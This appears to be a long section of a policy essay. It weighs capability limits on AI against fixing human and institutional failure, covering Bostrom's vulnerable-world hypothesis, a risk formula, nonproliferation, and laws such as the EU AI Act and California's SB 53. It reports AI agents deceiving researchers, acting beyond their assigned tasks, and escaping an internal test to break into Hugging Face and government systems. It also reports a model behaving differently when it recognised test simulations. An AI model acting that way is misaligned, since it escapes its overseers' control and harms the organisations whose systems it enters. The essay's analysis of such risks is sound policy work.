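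Safeguards in a model may be more worthwhile against misaligned conduct than against determined misuse, even though people help cause both. A criminal whose request is refused has a reason to look for another model, but a hospital that wants its own agent to behave well does not. So if the developer makes that agent less reckless, most of the benefit should remain.

The root cause of a harm and the best point of intervention are therefore separate questions. Knowing the cause may suggest a remedy that nobody had considered, but people can often find a remedy without it. Anthropic examined its training data and several generations of models to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, and could not identify a single root cause. It still found that adding more alignment exercises to training made biased reasoning less common.

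## Whether human fallibility counts for or against limits

People who favour limits on AI and people who oppose them often start from the same premise, that humans are unreliable. Supporters of limits conclude that unreliable people shouldn't hold very powerful tools, while opponents conclude that unreliable people shouldn't decide who holds them. Both conclusions are reasonable, so human fallibility alone can't settle whether to limit AI. Much depends on how many people would hold the tools, how many would control access to them, and which mistakes people could later undo.

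### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck rather than by being careful.

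His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his version, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and tries to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the excluded students would work out the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens eventually destroy many cities.

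The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

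This argument assumes very little about human nature. Even if most people were kind and careful, a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would still be in terrible danger. Training and education therefore wouldn't help much, because they improve the average person and the danger comes from the exceptions. Wentworth's garage fusion generator would be a black ball of this kind, except that its inventor never noticed it was one.

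Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has yet to see a data series for bombs, germs or computer hacking that shows small groups becoming able to do more and more damage, though many people warn of this trend. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

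Hanson's request for data is fair. The cyberattacks of 2026 provide some, since single operators did work that used to take a team, but stealing patient records is far less harmful than killing 15 per cent of humanity. However, a data series might give no warning of a discovery like Szilard's, because it would stay flat until someone put the glass, the metal and the battery together.

The story also supports restrictions less than it first appears to, because every restriction in it fails. Restrictions worked much better for the real bomb, mainly because its materials are scarce. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no other group was believed ever to have had one. AI resembles the real bomb as long as the strongest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, but once somebody publishes a model's weights, that model is more like the story's version with the battery.

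### Amodei's doubt about institutions

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) worries more about everyone's institutions than about a few fanatics. He thinks humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and he finds it deeply unclear whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. He has in mind an AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An ordinary lapse of judgment by that owner would be like one by the ruler of a country.

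In January he wanted governments to intervene as surgically as possible rather than impose drastic limits, because rules often backfire, especially for a technology that changes quickly, and because they can coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. So his doubt about human institutions extended to the ones that would write the rules. By September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he was calling for slower progress. That change is consistent with the condition he had set, and he could make it without thinking any better of governments.

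### One holder in a million

A formula makes the argument for limits more exact. Suppose that *N* people each hold a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same chance, *p*, of causing one by malice or mistake. A given holder avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

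1 − (1 − p)^N

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 holders and about 63 per cent with a million. A million holders would cause one catastrophe on average, but the chance is below 100 per cent because sometimes several holders would cause one and sometimes none would.

| Holders | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
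|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |

Restricting access lowers *N*, and limiting capabilities lowers *p* for everyone. As long as the risk is low, cutting either to a tenth cuts the risk to about a tenth.

Nobody knows *p*, though, and the results in the table depend heavily on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate from the deck, but AI forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, and neighbouring columns in the table are one order of magnitude apart.

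The formula can also be misleading when people are unsure whether there is any danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled which. Suppose, similarly, that *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe with a million holders falls from 63 per cent to 43, because there is a 50 per cent chance that *p* is zero. Finding out which value is right could then be more useful than changing the number of holders.

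The people with access aren't equally dangerous either. Imagine that only ten in a million would try to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The overall risk is about 65 per cent, almost the same as before, but the remedy is different. Identifying and excluding those ten would remove the whole risk, while turning away 900,000 people at random would leave about one of the ten with access.

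The assumption that holders act independently is probably the least realistic. Copies of one model share the same flaws, and criminals copy one another's methods. If all million holders would either cause a catastrophe together or refrain together, the chance of any catastrophe falls to one in a million, but if it happened, there would be a million catastrophes at once. Imitation could instead raise the risk, since a first attack may make a second more likely.

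The formula also leaves out defence. Some of those million holders would be hospitals and software makers, which might lower *p* for everyone else by repairing weak points. AI helps defenders less against a contagious disease than against cyberattacks, so the case for keeping *N* small is much stronger in biology.

Finally, *p* has to refer to some period of time. If it is one in a million each year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years, even with only 1,000 holders. A small *N* delays a catastrophe, and whether the delay is long enough depends on what people do in that time.

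### Fallible people write the limits

The same arithmetic can also be used to argue against concentration. A thousand holders who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe are about as likely to cause one as a million holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only five companies are allowed to build the most powerful AI, and that each has a 1 per cent chance every year of a disastrous failure, such as a reckless decision or the theft of its strongest model. The chance of at least one failure within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or almost 40 per cent.

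Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader case against *nonproliferation*, meaning policy that limits who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They first argue that it is very hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and some publish their code, data and methods in full. Even the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state or a rich company, so enforcement would take unprecedented international cooperation. Malicious people can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, inspecting data centres becomes less practical, and a government would need increasingly draconian measures to keep control.

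They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on restricting access to AI would be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model's weights, because it would have neglected downstream defences. Fewer people would also be able to notice mistakes, since only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

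Their most interesting claim is that distrust of users can lead people to give AI systems more power. A developer who doesn't trust the businesses that use its model may train the model to make safety decisions by itself, and may let it see a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. Autonomy and access to private data would help make a misaligned system dangerous. This is a good objection to those measures but a weak one to export controls on chips, which don't give any model more access to anything.

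A capability limit also differs from nonproliferation because, if no developer may build a model above a certain level, the rule doesn't divide the world into those who have such a model and those who don't. The objection about concentration then applies mainly to enforcement. Somebody has to inspect the data centres and decide who has broken the rule, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. The problem is much bigger for Bostrom, who thinks a general ability to survive black balls would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. The people conducting it would be as fallible as those they watched, and far more powerful.

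Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But someone who reasonably believes that an open-weight model endangers their life can't opt out of its release. The principle is harder to apply when allowing a release and banning it both impose something on people who disagree.

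### Two defences that pull apart

Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice is a dilemma, because protecting people from a superintelligence and protecting them from one another require opposite policies. Humanity would need to unite and control AI centrally to guard against a superintelligence. Guarding against terrorists, authoritarian governments and exploitative companies would mean stopping anyone from gaining too much power, often by making strong AI more widely available. They admit that this second approach, including support for open models, could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They don't expect a compromise between the two approaches to work.

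One reply is that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Nuclear weapons treaties didn't stop every country that wanted a bomb, but few people would call them useless. A rule that delays wide access by two years gives defenders that time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs still matters, because it means that most such rules will eventually stop working even if nobody repeals them.

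A stronger reply is that people can't undo wide access. As Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A government can lift a restriction it imposed by mistake, as the United States did in 2026 after the dispute over Anthropic's models, but a developer that publishes a model's weights by mistake can't get them back. If people are likely to misjudge which models are dangerous, they have a reason to start with restrictions, which they can reverse, and widen access as they learn more.

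This reply exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now, and prepare to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Preparing to change course is sensible for most policies, but it is of limited use here because a government could stop future releases while models already published would stay available.

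However, restrictions that are legally easy to reverse may still be hard to reverse in practice. A company that profits from having few competitors will lobby to keep the licence system that protects it, and a government that has built a surveillance network seldom dismantles it. If the few holders of powerful AI could use it to stay in power, that concentration of power might be as hard to undo as publishing a model. Starting with restrictions is therefore a good policy mainly when they are narrow, have an end date, and can be challenged by outsiders.

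The dilemma is also narrower than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some measures, such as greater transparency, help on either view. For example, a company that reports a break-in by its own agents helps both people who fear a superintelligence and people who fear careless companies. The two approaches do conflict over who may have the strongest models. In 2026 only a handful of companies had them, so their conduct that year is the best available evidence of what happens when a few fallible organisations maintain the limits themselves.

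### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

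OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence against the cynical view that a company will always release what it can sell. The decision was costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit and rejects the theory that the announcement was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

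But OpenAI didn't limit the model's capability by holding back its release. The model already existed, and OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm from models inside the company, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test.

One good decision is also weak evidence of how often a company gets such decisions wrong. OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September. On the day of the announcement, as Jackson points out, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to recognise the simulations, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI should have held it back too. But it had met the company's standard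 for release, and outside testers found it worrying.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. In August it announced that it was slowing development, just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't, according to TechSpot. OpenAI gave other reasons, including the Hugging Face attack, and the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Its training pause in September also followed public disclosures, including that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. If pressure contributed, the episode is partly evidence for outside control.

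However, competition could loosen companies' limits. Fortune (2025) reports that the safety framework OpenAI published that April lets the company change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm once criminals can use a rival's similar one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their limits. Five companies' safety frameworks would then give much less protection than five independent checks.

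People inside the industry describe the same pressure. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton includes Anthropic in this, and thinks it was partly luck that the company had no incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it will work for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which suggests it doesn't regard its own limits as enough.

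### The three dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't explain what the three had done.

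The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. A letter from the three says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

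Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make AI safer. Such a rule can have a good purpose, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches for commercial purposes just as severely. None of this is public, so the case isn't good evidence either way about whether OpenAI punishes people for caring about safety.

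The dismissals do show how much an outside evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. METR's investigators needed to talk to employees, whom OpenAI can dismiss. The three fear that what OpenAI said about their dismissals, internally and publicly, has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because a researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't know how much it is safe to tell METR, so the cautious choice is to say less.

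### Whether careful people should leave

The day before OpenAI's statement, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He describes his past thinking as motivated reasoning. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

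This is useful testimony about a kind of fallibility that rules against malice and negligence don't cover. Bengio was neither malicious nor careless, and he understood the technology as well as anyone. If he could misjudge the danger for that long, a company's staff could sincerely approve a model they should have stopped. But his account doesn't show how common this is among the people now working on frontier models. Someone who has stayed might answer that motivated reasoning can also make quitting look more useful than it is.

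It is harder to say whether leaving reduces the danger. If the most careful employees go, the people who decide about the next GPT-6.1 Astra will on average be less careful, and evaluators like METR will find fewer people inside who want to help them. But the company also loses talent and the reassurance that a respected safety team gives the public, and a former employee can often speak more freely. Much probably depends on where the person goes. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, so the expertise moved to an organisation that checks the companies.

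Those who distrust the companies mostly want someone else to enforce the limits. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their letter, they also asked for AI breaches to be made public. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, and notes that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

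A regulator's staff wouldn't lose customers when a model was late, so they would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the companies at the same time. But they wouldn't be wiser or more honest than OpenAI's staff, and they would make other mistakes. A single international regulator would be a single point of failure in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and governments also hide embarrassing findings, as the Pentagon did with its review of the Minab strike. The request to publish breaches is valuable because publication would let outsiders catch the regulator's mistakes as well as the companies'.

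## What each framing changes in law, research and spending

The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 stole patient records from healthcare providers. Suppose one of the victims was a hospital with a weak VPN gateway, and the hospital, the model's developer and the government all want to prevent a repeat. They have limited money and staff, and what they do first depends a good deal on which framing they start from.

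### One hospital, two plans

| | Capability-limiting framing | Human-failure framing |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure beforehand | Whether a model can find weak gateways and break in without help | How many gateways the hospital has left exposed, and how fast it can restore its records |
| Who has a duty to act | The model's developer, and a regulator able to stop it | The hospital's managers, its software suppliers and the police |
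| What the money buys | Model tests, alignment research, inspections of developers | Sign-in checks, backups, staff training, criminal investigations |
| What investigators ask afterwards | What the model could do, and at what point someone should have held it back | Who knew about the gateway, and why nobody repaired it |
| What counts as success | New models can't run such a campaign, or arrive only after hospitals have prepared | Attackers don't reach the records or interrupt care |

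Under the capability-limiting plan, the hospital has to do almost nothing. This helps a small clinic with no security staff, because a limit that works protects it automatically. But if the limit fails, or the criminal finds an older model that is good enough, the clinic is no better prepared than before. The human-failure plan works against any model, and against criminals who don't use AI. Its weakness is that thousands of hospitals have to carry it out separately, and the poorest will probably do it worst.

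The two plans also burden different people. Under the first, developers lose sales and their customers wait longer for better models. Under the second, the hospital pays for protection against a danger that others helped create, unless the government pays for it.

The two framings can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted attacks on a country's hospitals rise from 20 to 40 a year, while new defences help cut days of disrupted care from 30 to 10. Someone who wanted to keep criminals from gaining this capability would call that a failure, while a hospital manager would call it a success, though the manager might change their mind if an attack got through the defences.

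### Where six instruments place duties

Most rules mix the two framings. In the table, a rule leans towards capability if its duties depend mainly on what a model can do and fall on the company that built it. It leans towards human failure if its duties depend mainly on how people make, sell or use a system.

| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
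| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 | Model developers | Capability |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Organisations that make, sell or use the systems | Human failure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Capability, but enforced through company procedures |
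| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software makers | Human failure |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Version 3.0 replaced 2.0 on 14 September 2026 | Under 2.0, developers, users and sector regulators, without legal force | Mixed in 2.0 |
| US export-control directive on Anthropic's models | Issued in June 2026, since lifted | Anthropic | Capability as the reason, access as the remedy |

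None of the binding instruments caps AI capabilities. Even those that lean toward limiting them mostly require companies to test, document and report.

### The two halves of the EU AI Act

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with *systemic risk* must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Anthropic now recommends for American law. This threshold has the usual weaknesses of one based on computation. As Singhal notes, the Act ties these risks to a model's "high-impact capabilities" but measures their consequences across society. The European Commission's power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses, is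 the closest this half of the Act comes to a capability limit.

The other half applies to *high-risk* systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains that the duties fall on providers, importers, distributors and deployers (the organisations that use a system). A deployer has to follow the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. The oversight requirement directly addresses the problem of a nurse or officer who approves every output because they lack the time or permission to disagree.

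Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July that year, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

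National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. It also prohibits two more uses of AI and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. But the amendment postpones the rules for hospitals and employers while those for the most powerful models stay in force, so until late 2027 the Act will focus more on capability in practice than its text does.

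In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize high-risk categories for a different reason: risk may vary more between tasks in one field than between fields. For example, an insurer might use AI to decide claims, or only to turn scanned forms into text. The Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that do only a narrow procedural task, though someone still has to judge what counts as narrow.

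Neither half fits the hospital break-in very well. The developer must report serious incidents, but lawmakers defined an incident with AI *systems* in mind, so the definition is awkward to apply to a *model*. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that wording could defeat the rule's purpose, and that officials should interpret it in light of that purpose. Even on a generous reading, it isn't obvious that a theft counts as an incident when the model did what its user told it to do.

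The weak gateway falls under a different law, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires larger healthcare providers to manage their backups and, where appropriate, to require more than a password to sign in. Their senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for breaches of these rules. A comparison of AI laws alone will leave out NIS2 and miss much of what governments already do about human failure.

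### California's threshold

SB 53's provisions put it on the capability side. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

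The law's methods are mostly institutional, however. It relies on published procedures and protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR among the recipients of these reports. This looks like a gap now that evaluators are starting to work inside the companies.

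The law also sets a very high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ransoms of $500,000 from each of the roughly 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion case would have totalled about $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the damage threshold. A state legislature can reasonably reserve a law for the worst cases, but hospitals shouldn't expect this one to produce reports about the attacks they are most likely to face.

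### Who pays for the damage

SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to report an incident, but as Singhal points out, it creates no new liability for the harm itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does cover liability for harm, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the provider as its manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the evidence is too technical for the person to prove the defect, a court can sometimes presume it.

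If an attacker got into the hospital's network through a flaw in its VPN software and a patient died because the doctors couldn't open her records, her family might have a claim against the software's maker. The attacker's role in the death wouldn't reduce the maker's liability. The claim would be much weaker if the software was sound but the hospital had configured it badly. Patients whose records were only stolen would have to rely on data protection law, because the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaks.

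Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants liability to continue alongside regulation. He would hold AI companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, divide responsibility according to fault, and not let compliance with a safety law protect them from claims. His standard is weaker than the European one because the patient's family would have to prove carelessness. Singhal would go further than either by requiring a developer that kept its training practices closed to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard.

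Liability belongs mainly to the human-failure framing, because it tries to make companies more careful without restricting what they build. It works best for harms that are common enough to reach a court and small enough for a company to pay for. Someone worried about a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, or leaves nobody to sue, has good reason to want other safeguards too. Amodei agrees that liability isn't enough by itself.

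### China's framework and an American order

Version 2.0 of China's framework, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, thoroughly mixes the two framings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the effects of AI on jobs, the spread of open-source models, and the Communist Party's long-standing concern with what information people see. Singhal quotes its warning that future systems might "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", and thinks it went further on this risk than the American and European instruments.

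Yet version 2.0 set no capability limit. It offered a way to grade risks, which each sector's regulators were supposed to adapt, so a hospital regulator could grade a triage system differently from a chatbot. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it also gave technical recommendations for every stage from development to use. The framework wasn't binding, so its effect depended on whether regulators adopted its suggestions.

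The US directive of June 2026 was a binding order with hardly any framework behind it. It led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a possible jailbreak, though the company disputed the danger. Domino and Weedon report that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence. The models were available again by 1 July, and Anthropic later published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a programme for outsiders to report them.

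The suspension took Fable 5 away from defenders as well as attackers. A hospital that had begun using it to look for its own weak gateways would have lost access too. That loss might have been justified to stop a serious attack, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the officials prevented one or misjudged the danger.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs were not enough, though they had seemed to be all that was politically possible. His November outline for a federal law is more demanding. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

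1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
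3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic already does voluntarily.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators address institutional failure, while the last two principles limit capability. Testing could serve either purpose, depending on what happens after a bad result. Amodei starts from the belief that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. A supporter of the human-failure framing could agree with that and still reject the speed limits.

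The power to block a model is probably the most important part. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his template in June, since aircraft must pass inspection before carrying passengers. In November he added that blocking decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June directive shows why a company might want such a process written down.

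The power's effect also depends on when officials could use it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law uses the same figures. A model that made hospital extortion much easier might never reach them.

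*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways to carry out the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. People in the other camp would probably also find it easier to accept, since a company with good enough safeguards could keep training and releasing models. But a federal centre would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, and it would rely on much the same tests and judgments as the companies' own frameworks do.

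Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. Democrats, who have made AI regulation a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Four groups of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, want governments to make society more resilient, and they sort the policies for doing so into four groups.

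The first consists of policies that help with almost any shock, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets. The second lays the groundwork for good decisions about AI, for example by funding research on its risks, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and hiring more technical experts into government. The third contains defences useful however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

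The fourth group would help if AI remains a fairly normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It includes open model releases and other ways of promoting competition, making AI widely available for defence, and *polycentricity*, which means several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on the first three groups, and they recommend the fourth cautiously, for now.

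Comparing the four groups with Amodei's principles shows how much the camps have in common. The table gives the likely position of someone who favours capability limits and the position that follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Others in either camp may disagree.

| Measure | Supporters of capability limits | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Accept | Accept |
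| Embedded evaluators and mandatory testing | Accept | Could accept, as a source of evidence |
| Better defences for hospitals and software | Accept, but think them insufficient | Accept, as a main defence |
| Government power to block a model | Accept | Likely to think it harmful if it works as a licence |
| Speed limits on development | Accept | Likely to think them misdirected |
| Export controls on chips | Mostly accept | Think them harmful in the long run |
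| Open release of very capable models | Mostly think it harmful | Accept, with caution |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to speed limits for a different reason than they object to licences. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, so the speed at which AI methods improve matters less than people suppose. Adoption is already slow in safety-critical fields like medicine.

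The events of 2026 count against this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of an internal test, and no customer had deployed them. AI companies also use their own models heavily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. So at least one industry, the one that builds the next models, has adopted AI very quickly, whatever happens in hospitals.

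The disagreement over restrictions extends to the models themselves. Nonproliferation, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, includes techniques for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge and limits on how customers can retrain it. They think nonproliferation measures, with few exceptions, make society less resilient. That seems too strict for biology, where a single failure could be irreversible, and narrowly removing dangerous knowledge might well be one of the exceptions. Shared measures will not settle the camps' disagreements about who should hold powerful AI, which revive the dispute over concentrated power.

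### What researchers study

People who think capability is the main danger want to know what models can do, whether they try to deceive their testers, and how to train them not to. Their usual projects are capability tests, alignment research and methods for looking inside a model. People who think the main danger is human failure want to know how attackers actually use AI, when doctors notice that its advice is wrong, which incidents organisations hide, and what would make a manager act on a warning.

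Testing a system on its own isn't enough, as a hospital example shows. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the sepsis it detected had already been detected by doctors. Researchers found these problems by studying the tool in use.

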